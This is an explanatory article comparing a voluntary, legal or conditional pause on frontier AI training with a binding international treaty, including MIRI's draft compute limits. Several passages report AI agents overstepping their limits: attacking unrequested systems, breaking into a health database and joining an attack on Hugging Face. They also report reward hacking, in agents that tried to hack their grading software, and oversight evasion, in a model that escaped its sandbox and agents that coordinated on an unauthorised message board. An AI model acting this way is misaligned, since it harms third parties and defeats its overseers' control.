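# A Pause on Giant AI Experiments or a Binding Treaty: Two Responses to Frontier AI Risk

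## What a pause and a treaty each mean

A pause and a binding treaty are two proposals for holding back the most capable general-purpose AI systems until people know how to keep them safe. A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary stop on training systems above a stated level. A binding treaty is a written agreement that creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, made the pause a public cause in March 2023. It called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Others have since argued that only states acting together can make such a pause hold.

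### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (called parameters or weights) that a computer uses to turn text, and often images or sound, into an output. The numbers start out random, so the output is gibberish. In pretraining, the developer's software runs the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages from an enormous collection of text, measures the error, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months. In post-training, developers train the network further on worked examples and graded tasks, so that it follows instructions or works as an agent, carrying out long jobs on a computer by itself. Developers don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, so they have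 to test a finished model to learn what it can do.

The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a network with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Ten thousand of them would finish the run in about 17 days, while sixteen would take about 30 years.

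Regulators like to use computation as a measure largely because of that arithmetic. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, when there is no model to test, and large totals need large collections of chips, which inspectors can in principle find and count. The 2023 letter covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, but gave no measure of power. Nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested a threshold on training computation, on the ground that most researchers considered it a good proxy. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses training computation, and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk.

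Training computation becomes a less accurate proxy for a system's ability over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. A compute cap, a legal limit on the computation used to train one system, therefore permits more capable systems each year unless someone lowers it. Under the draft treaty described in MIRI's *Summary*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team published in November 2025, a technical body could revise the limits, and states would restrict research into more efficient training.

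### The dangers both proposals address

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that people can no longer correct them or shut them down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a case in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the software that graded their performance. The damage was minor, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast by a competitor of OpenAI, though he added that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic too.

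An AI system that follows instructions can still be misused if a person directs it to a harmful end, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute pointed to a 2022 experiment in which researchers showed that a model meant for designing medicines could generate novel biochemical weapons.

Another danger is that progress outruns oversight. This danger is most acute with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which do the same in turn, with little human work. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, gives figures on how far this had gone by the middle of 2026. In March 2024 the company's best model could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later its best model could do the same with tasks that take twelve hours. By May 2026 Claude wrote more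 than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and human review of that code had become a bottleneck. Lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, as Favaro and Clark concede, but the bottleneck is a small-scale example of oversight falling behind, because people were checking code more slowly than AI produced it.

People who share these fears differ widely on how large the risks are, and much of their disagreement over whether to seek a pause or a treaty stems from this. MIRI holds that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), wrote that developers and governments can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

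### Why no developer wants to stop alone

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. They said they were turning to a government because each company and each country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to stop or continue, and both would rather stop together than race. Whether they stop together depends on what A would do if it knew for certain that B had stopped. If A would stop too, the only obstacle is trust, and reliable information about B's data centres is enough to remove it. Game theorists call this an assurance game. But A might prefer to continue and take the lead. In that case A continues whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and they end up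 in the race that neither wanted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and solving it takes penalties or rewards that change the payoffs, because better information is not enough.

Favaro and Clark's essay supports both readings. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so, which is how a player in an assurance game behaves. They also called the incentive to continue in secret while others hold back "enormous", since whoever continues could take the lead. No developer has yet had to act on such a promise, so its worth is hard to judge.

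In his November essay, Amodei wrote that at most a few months usually separate the leading US companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months (quoted on LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In 2023 the Future of Life Institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. On Amodei's figures, a country that stopped alone for that long could lose most of its lead.

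### Four instruments

A voluntary pause is a developer's own decision to stop, and the developer can start or end it immediately. When Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model in November 2026, for example, no outside authority had ordered the delay or could extend it.

A pause required by national law applies to every developer within a country's reach, willing or not. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. That requires a legislature willing to act. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that such legislation had largely stalled in the United States by late 2026, but thought this could change once Democrats took control of Congress in January. A president hostile to regulation could still veto a bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds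 vote in each house to override the veto.

A conditional pause is a promise to stop if others verifiably stop too, or if a stated danger sign appears. Anthropic expects that it would stop under the first condition, but has not firmly pledged to. Amodei came close to promising the second kind of pause when he wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he named no test result or event that would establish this. Favaro and Clark set a stricter standard, requiring a credible pause to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions are met.

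Pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability growth without a stop, is a separate idea, and Amodei distinguishes it from a halt in training.

Unlike all of these, a binding treaty is a commitment that states make to one another, and a later government inherits the obligation. "Binding" can also be used without a legal meaning. In September 2026, six companies signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord was industry self-regulation, with no legal force between states.

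### How a treaty comes to bind

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets most of the general rules. Negotiators agree on a text, which their governments then sign. For most arms control treaties, signing does not yet oblige a government to carry out the treaty, only to refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose. A government gives full consent when it ratifies the treaty, usually after approval at home. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must agree before the president can ratify. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides.

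Even a ratified treaty may not be in force, because its text sets which states, or how many, must ratify first. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty needed ratification only by the United States and the Soviet Union, and it took effect in June 1988, less than six months after signature. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by three nuclear powers and forty other states, which took from July 1968 to March 1970. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. The US Senate refused in 1999, other states on the list have not ratified either, and the treaty has never entered into force. MIRI chose a narrow condition for its draft treaty, which begins with the United States and China and lets other countries join later.

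Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith, but states that did not join have no obligations under it. A treaty usually does not bind companies directly, so each member has to pass or apply its own laws. A working AI treaty would therefore rely on national statutes and agencies.

States can also leave a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required six, which the United States gave in 2019. MIRI proposes twelve months, during which the departing state would have to cooperate with steps to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. A state determined to leave would have strong reason to resist those steps.

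### The instruments compared

| | Voluntary pause | Pause required by national law | Conditional pause | Binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers that agree, by their word alone | All developers within the country's jurisdiction | Whoever made the promise, once the condition holds | States that ratify; companies through national law |
| What is limited | Whatever the developer names, such as one training run | Training above the level in the statute | Usually training at or near the frontier | Whatever the parties agree; in the draft from MIRI, training above 10²⁴ FLOP, large unmonitored chip clusters and some research |
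| For how long | As long as the developer chooses; the 2023 letter asked for at least six months | Until the law expires or the legislature repeals it | Until the condition lapses or the agreed test for lifting it is met | Until the treaty ends or a party withdraws |
| Who checks | The developer, or evaluators it lets in | A national regulator and the courts | Other developers or an outside body, with methods still to be built | An international body, national agencies and intelligence services |
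| What happens to a violator | Bad publicity; perhaps lost staff and customers | Fines, court orders or prosecution | The others resume | Dispute procedures, then sanctions; in the draft from MIRI, military action as a last resort |
| How soon it could start | At once | Months to years | The promise at once, the stop only when the condition holds | Months after signature at best, with negotiation before that; possibly never |

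The columns can overlap. A treaty may impose a pause, as MIRI's draft does. It caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass and that about thirty models had passed by 2025. Frontier training would stop on the day such a treaty took effect and resume only if the parties agreed. A legislature could also write a conditional pause into law that suspends training at home only while a rival country does the same.

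### Timeline, March 2023 to December 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause of at least six months.
- Autumn 2025: The Future of Life Institute releases the Statement on Superintelligence, a call for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.
- November 2025: MIRI's governance team publishes its draft treaty.
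- July 2026: Employees of frontier AI companies issue *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 18 August 2026: Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI has paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for slower development; Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk back him, as Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reports on 12 September.
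- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic discloses that it has delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports, so the delay runs through December; the same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

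## The case for an immediate pause

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the March 2023 letter in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign, and it has gathered 31,810 signatures. OpenAI had conceded in a statement on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks) that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of their computing use. The institute started its argument from this concession and said that the point had come.

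### The terms of the 2023 letter

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and it set no maximum. GPT-4 was the frontier at the time, since OpenAI had released it only eight days earlier. Laboratories that were behind could keep training until they matched GPT-4, so the terms restricted OpenAI the most.

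The pause also had to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. If some stayed out, they would gain from the others' restraint. If the laboratories could not arrange such a pause quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The institute did not define "quickly" or say which governments should act.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. Any system built to these protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would turn from building larger models to making existing ones more accurate, interpretable and robust. Developers were also to help policymakers set up AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks that distinguish real from synthetic content, a certification system,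 liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

The pause would have applied only to the largest training runs of the largest developers. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute said it was not asking to stop all AI research and development, or the use of systems already on the market. ChatGPT would have stayed online, and a hospital could have kept developing software to read X-rays.

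### Why start with a pause

A pause of this kind needs very few people to agree. In 2023 only a handful of companies could afford to train a model beyond GPT-4, and their chief executives could have stopped without waiting for legislation. The institute believed that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. On this view, the companies were in an assurance game. The advantage of having so few players faded, however, because training at GPT-4's scale had become common by 2025.

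Stopping is also easier to undo than continuing. A developer that pauses can save a half-trained network and resume from the same point months later, though its chips will sit idle and its investors will grow impatient. If it continues and thieves copy the model's weights, it has no way to take the model back.

Nor does a pause have to wait until experts agree on how large the risk is. Suppose that a six-month delay costs society an amount C, that a catastrophe would cost L, and that a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by d. The pause is then worth its cost when

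d × L > C, or equivalently d > C / L

If a catastrophe would do ten thousand times as much harm as the delay, a pause only has to lower its probability by more than 0.01 percentage points to be worthwhile. People who put the total risk at 1% and at 25% could both accept this argument without agreeing on the risk.

This argument works only if d is positive, meaning that a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe. If a pause instead raises that probability, by handing the lead to a less careful rival or letting unused computing power pile up for a sudden jump afterwards, a large L counts against it. The argument can therefore unite people who disagree about the size of the risk, but it won't persuade those who think a pause would make things worse, and most of the serious opposition comes from them.

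### Gaps in the design

The institute defended six months as too short for rivals to catch up, but gave no argument that it was long enough. In its FAQ, it conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that the pause would at least channel political will towards it. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. A pause long enough to finish that kind of work would also let rivals close much of the gap, so the institute's reassurance about competitors applied only to the six-month minimum it had requested.

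It was also unclear who would judge whether a planned system was "more powerful than GPT-4". The FAQ restates the limit as models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test, since a smaller network trained on more or better data can outperform a larger one. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training computation secret, so its competitors could not have applied either test with confidence. A published threshold in FLOP, which the institute suggested in the same FAQ, would have solved most of these problems for a short pause. If better algorithms cut the computation required for a given ability to a third each year, six months of progress would benefit a laboratory training at the limit as much as using about 1.7 times the computation. Over three years the factor would be 27, and the limit would no longer hold back much.

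In a criminal trial, a judge or jury decides whether the prosecution has proved its case "beyond a reasonable doubt." The institute did not specify who would make that decision for AI or what test a system would have to pass. Taken literally, the standard requires near-certainty about models that do not exist yet, but developers learn what a model can do largely by training it and then testing it. Quite possibly, no protocol written in 2023 could have met the standard.

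The institute set out no procedure for deciding whether to extend the pause, and without one, training would probably restart when the pause ended. A laboratory that thought the protocols were unfinished would have to persuade every competitor to wait again, after each had spent six months preparing its next run.

The institute's own precedent worked better in this respect. In 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). The following February, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed to replace the halt with safety rules graded by hazard, so it ended when there were rules to replace it rather than on a fixed date. But many of those biologists relied on public grants, which the US government could withhold from anyone who broke the rules. AI companies raise their own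 money, so governments have no such easy way to enforce rules on them.

### What the laboratories did

No laboratory paused training on the letter's terms. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing the company's own schedule, and he criticised the letter at the same event. Nor did any government impose a moratorium on training, which the letter had called for if the laboratories did not pause.

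Six months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute published statements from signatories in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The psychologist Gary Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", saying there were no new laws and no major company had committed to opening up its training data. Max Tegmark, a physicist and the institute's president, spoke of an "ongoing arms race". He told the Guardian that week that many company leaders had privately said they wanted a pause. He said they were trapped in a race to the bottom and that no company could stop alone.

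Tegmark's explanation rests on private conversations, and an executive risks little by telling a campaigner that he would stop if others did. But some executives have since said much the same in public. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. If Tegmark was right, the letter failed because it called for all key actors to stop verifiably but gave companies no way to check that their rivals had stopped.

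A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He objected that even the more careful developers continued their experiments until these became clearly dangerous, and only then considered a pause. OpenAI's pause in August 2026, after a model had escaped its test environment, fits that description well. Aguirre concluded that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside", and most people calling for a pause since then have looked to legislatures, courts or treaties.

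### PauseAI

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded the protest movement PauseAI in the spring of 2023. It wants a worldwide halt to training the most powerful general-purpose systems, but would leave existing and specialised AI alone. A treaty would authorise the halt, and an international agency would oversee training. The halt would have no six-month limit and would end once developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control.

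PauseAI's version deals with the problem of what happens when a pause expires, because it lasts until a condition is met. But it loses much of the original idea's appeal, because it has to wait for states to negotiate, whereas companies could have begun the 2023 pause within a week. Someone would still have to certify that the condition holds, and a requirement of democratic control is at least as open to dispute as one of safety.

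### Sanders's letter and bills

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill's findings quote the 2023 letter at length. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States from the day it became law. The ban would cover any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws that provide for federal review of AI products before release, protect workers, and limit the effects of data centres on electricity bills and the environment. One of those laws would also have to expressly lift the moratorium.

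A construction site is much easier to find than a training run, so compliance with the bill would be relatively easy to verify. But the bill would not stop any training, because developers could keep using the data centres they already had. Frontier models would continue to improve for as long as existing chips and better algorithms allowed.

In an open letter in August, Sanders (2026) asked Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to pause voluntarily and quoted their companies' own promises. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause scaling whenever it outpaced the company's safety procedures. Meta had written in 2025 that it would stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that it could not mitigate, and OpenAI had made a similar promise. Sanders said that AI had reached that threshold. However, the promises are hard to enforce because each company assesses for itself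 whether its models have reached it. Sanders warned that the Senate would act if the companies did not. Government action had also been the fallback in the 2023 letter.

Twenty-four days later, Sanders's *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) demanded an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. His main evidence was the July incident at OpenAI. According to *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (Tech Times UK, 2026), about 1,200 of the company's agents found an unauthorised message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages in a week, and around 700 later joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

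The legislation behind the slogan is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the forthcoming bill the same day in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The bill would stop all "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Its ban on superintelligence would have no end date. A company that violated the pause or the ban could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also require the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

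The bill's definitions need work. In his September essay, Sanders described superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and beyond human control. But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is a far lower bar than surpassing all of them, and a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale in late 2026 clear it. The agency would then have to supervise their destruction. The summary gives no threshold for the temporary pause, in FLOP or any other unit.

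After Sanders quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the OpenAI incident, Patel replied that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover. "Pause to do what?" he asked. He would support a pause to ensure that the systems about to set off rapid self-improvement are well monitored, reliably aligned (pursuing the goals their makers intend) and able to align their successors. He doubted that a global pause would last, and thought that starting one too early could use up the chance to pause.

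The bill's answer is that the pause allows time to set up a regulator. But Patel was asking about a technical goal, and an agency can open and publish rules while nobody knows how to tell whether a model is aligned. Researchers might also solve the technical problem while the Senate refuses to confirm the agency's head, and the pause would then continue for no good reason. Congress could address both problems by specifying in the law what evidence a developer must produce before training resumes.

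*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports a later speech to the Senate in which Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said that he would "rather be safe than sorry". The argument is again that an unnecessary pause would do less harm than failing to pause when the danger is real. People who think that an early pause is dangerous would again reply that it is not the safe choice.

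### The California lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the five defendants from developing or deploying new AI models. Neither the laboratories nor Congress had imposed such a halt. It would last until the companies can address the alleged risks, according to *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026), Slashdot's digest of the press coverage.

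The legal basis for a court-ordered pause would be California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets courts order a company to stop them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are letting AI improve itself recursively and working towards general intelligence or superintelligence at all. The other three are releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe, that break into other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control.

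The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the community's health or property. To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

Much of the case consists of the companies' own warnings. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites a share-offering document, filed the same week, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements help show that the companies foresaw the danger, but a forecast of harm does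 not by itself make a present practice unlawful.

The plaintiffs' case is stronger on the recent break-ins, because unauthorised access to computers is already illegal. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health database, for example. But a judge who accepted this argument could order better containment without stopping development. The request for a freeze depends on the plaintiffs' further claim that no reliable method of control exists, and deciding that would probably require a long dispute between expert witnesses. By mid-November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. An order would bind only the defendants, so other developers, including those in China, could carry on.

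State governments have asked for less than a freeze on all frontier development. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states sued in October, partly to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A judge may find either request easier to grant than a broader freeze because each names one company and a condition it could at least try to meet.

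AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies broke competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would also have been an agreement among a few competitors to limit what they produce. Whatever its merits, the suit gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against any joint pause that the government has not ordered or exempted from competition law.

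## The case for a binding treaty

A government can order a joint pause, or exempt a joint pause from competition law, but only within its own borders, and the danger crosses borders. If a developer in one country loses control of a system that can copy itself across the internet, or thieves steal a model that can help design a pathogen, people in a country that has halted training face the same threat as people in a country that continued. Supporters of a treaty conclude that no state can protect its citizens from frontier AI by restricting only its own companies.

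### Why the promise has to come from states

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, include the full text of its draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together and left everyone else free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A pause therefore gains only the time it takes the strongest developer outside it to catch up. It is unclear whether six months or two years would be enough, because nobody knows how far the present frontier is from superintelligence.

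A company that keeps its promise to stop can't search the data centre of a rival that breaks one, demand its records of chip purchases or fine it. Governments can do all of this at home. Abroad, they have satellites, intelligence services, export controls and sanctions, and they can agree to admit each other's inspectors. They therefore have both the inspections needed in an assurance game and the penalties needed in a prisoner's dilemma.

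States may also cheat. Scher and colleagues thought that large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that this could change as governments grasped the strategic value of superintelligence. A treaty binds a foreign defence ministry, at least in law, while a voluntary pledge by OpenAI or an order from a Californian judge does not.

This is why a treaty would achieve more than a pledge if the main powers joined and kept it, but it doesn't show that they would join. The treaty would also have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American technological lead, expose sensitive information to foreign inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable.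 Someone who puts the chance at one in a million could accept the whole argument about borders and still reject the treaty.

### Three simpler designs

The simplest design is a ceiling on computation, which Miotti (2023) proposed setting at 10²⁴ FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Member states would prohibit any AI system above that limit, military or civilian. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could proceed if they showed they followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved. They would also ban human-level AI, regardless of how much computation it used.

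Miotti's ban covers possessing and using such systems as well as developing them. GPT-4 had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and was already on sale, so on a literal reading every member state would have had to withdraw it. The ban is much harsher than the pause letter of the same year, which did not restrict existing products.

The institutional clauses are weaker. The treaty would enter into force sixty days after any two states ratify it, so two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force without slowing AI development. Members would negotiate the enforcement agency afterwards, although Miotti gives that agency the two hardest jobs: adjusting the thresholds and judging whether the evidence of safety is good enough to lift the moratorium.

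An open letter from the same year called for an international AI treaty. The treaty would set global limits on training computation, with a procedure for lowering them. It would also create a shared safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, and a commission to monitor compliance. Finally, it would give everyone access, through an online interface, to AI models whose abilities stay within estimated safe limits. A country that can use a good model has less reason to race to build one. Access is therefore a sensible inducement for states that want AI for hospitals and offices, but a weaker one for a state that wants a military advantage, since whoever runs the interface can also switch it off.

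The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which training continues until a danger sign appears. Developers working above a computation threshold would have their models, information security and management audited. An international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The proposal is attractive because a government could sign without believing that disaster is near, as long as it agreed that it would want to stop if that were the case.

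This works only if the institutes can recognise the danger in time. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could, because the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities. They also point out that once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm simply by running, limits on training are no longer enough. Governments then have to control what people do with existing models, which takes more invasive measures. A supporter of the conditional treaty could answer that the institutes should set their trigger well below the danger level. But the institutes would then be guessing at a safe level too, and would have to enforce it against a company that had already paid for most of its training run.

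### MIRI's draft: purpose and membership

Scher and colleagues would begin with a halt. They would also add an inventory of the world's AI chips and restrictions on research, which a ceiling alone lacks. The first of their treaty's fifteen articles prohibits members from developing or deploying superintelligence, or permitting anyone in their territory to do so. They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

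No laboratory could safely test whether a model meets that definition. The article therefore has members presume that a developer who exceeds the computation limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Members only have to establish how large the training run was, whatever the developer says it was for.

The authors expect most other countries to follow the United States and China into the agreement, partly under pressure from those two. Countries would also have a practical reason to join, because only members could own large clusters of AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and exporters would refuse sales to outsiders by default. Taiwan is an awkward case because it manufactures most of the world's AI chips and its status is in dispute with China. The authors suggest a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already admits international nuclear inspectors without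 being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The limits on training

The draft sets three thresholds. The times in the last column assume sixteen H100 chips, each running at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on sixteen chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 18 days |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and expected computation; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing; only techniques on an approved list | 18 days to 5 years |
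| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited | More than 6 months |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 5 years |

The agreement sets a separate limit for older models because nobody can recall them. By the authors' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and had openly released the weights of many. Under the agreement, people could keep using these models and companies could keep selling access to them, but nobody could improve them greatly through further training.

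The ceiling is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and would rather limit what a system can do, using computation only as a proxy. Their technical body could grant exemptions, even above the ceiling, for work such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

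### Why sixteen chips matter

Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips, so a rule that applies to seventeen looks excessive. The reason for it is arithmetic. At 40% use, sixteen chips deliver

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

and a run at the ceiling takes

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years.

Scher and colleagues assume that the cheat stores numbers in an eight-bit format, which the chip processes about twice as fast, and keeps the chips busy half the time. The run then takes two years rather than five. Either is too slow to tempt most people, but adding chips shortens the run proportionally. A run that takes five years on sixteen chips would take six months on 160 and a month on 1,000. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen, 1,000 chips would cost around $30 million, which many companies and nearly all governments could afford. The ceiling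 on training would therefore have little effect if governments tracked only the giant data centres.

Any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s would count as a covered cluster. MIRI compares that limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips in the same building or connected by fast links would count together, so an owner could not avoid the limit by dividing sixty chips among four rooms.

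Each member would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find all its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Members would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. They would count a broken chip as working until officials had certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but would be monitored. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

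Tracking of new chips would begin in the factory. The governing council could also limit annual chip production so that no member accumulates enough chips to build superintelligence quickly after leaving the treaty.

### The restrictions on research

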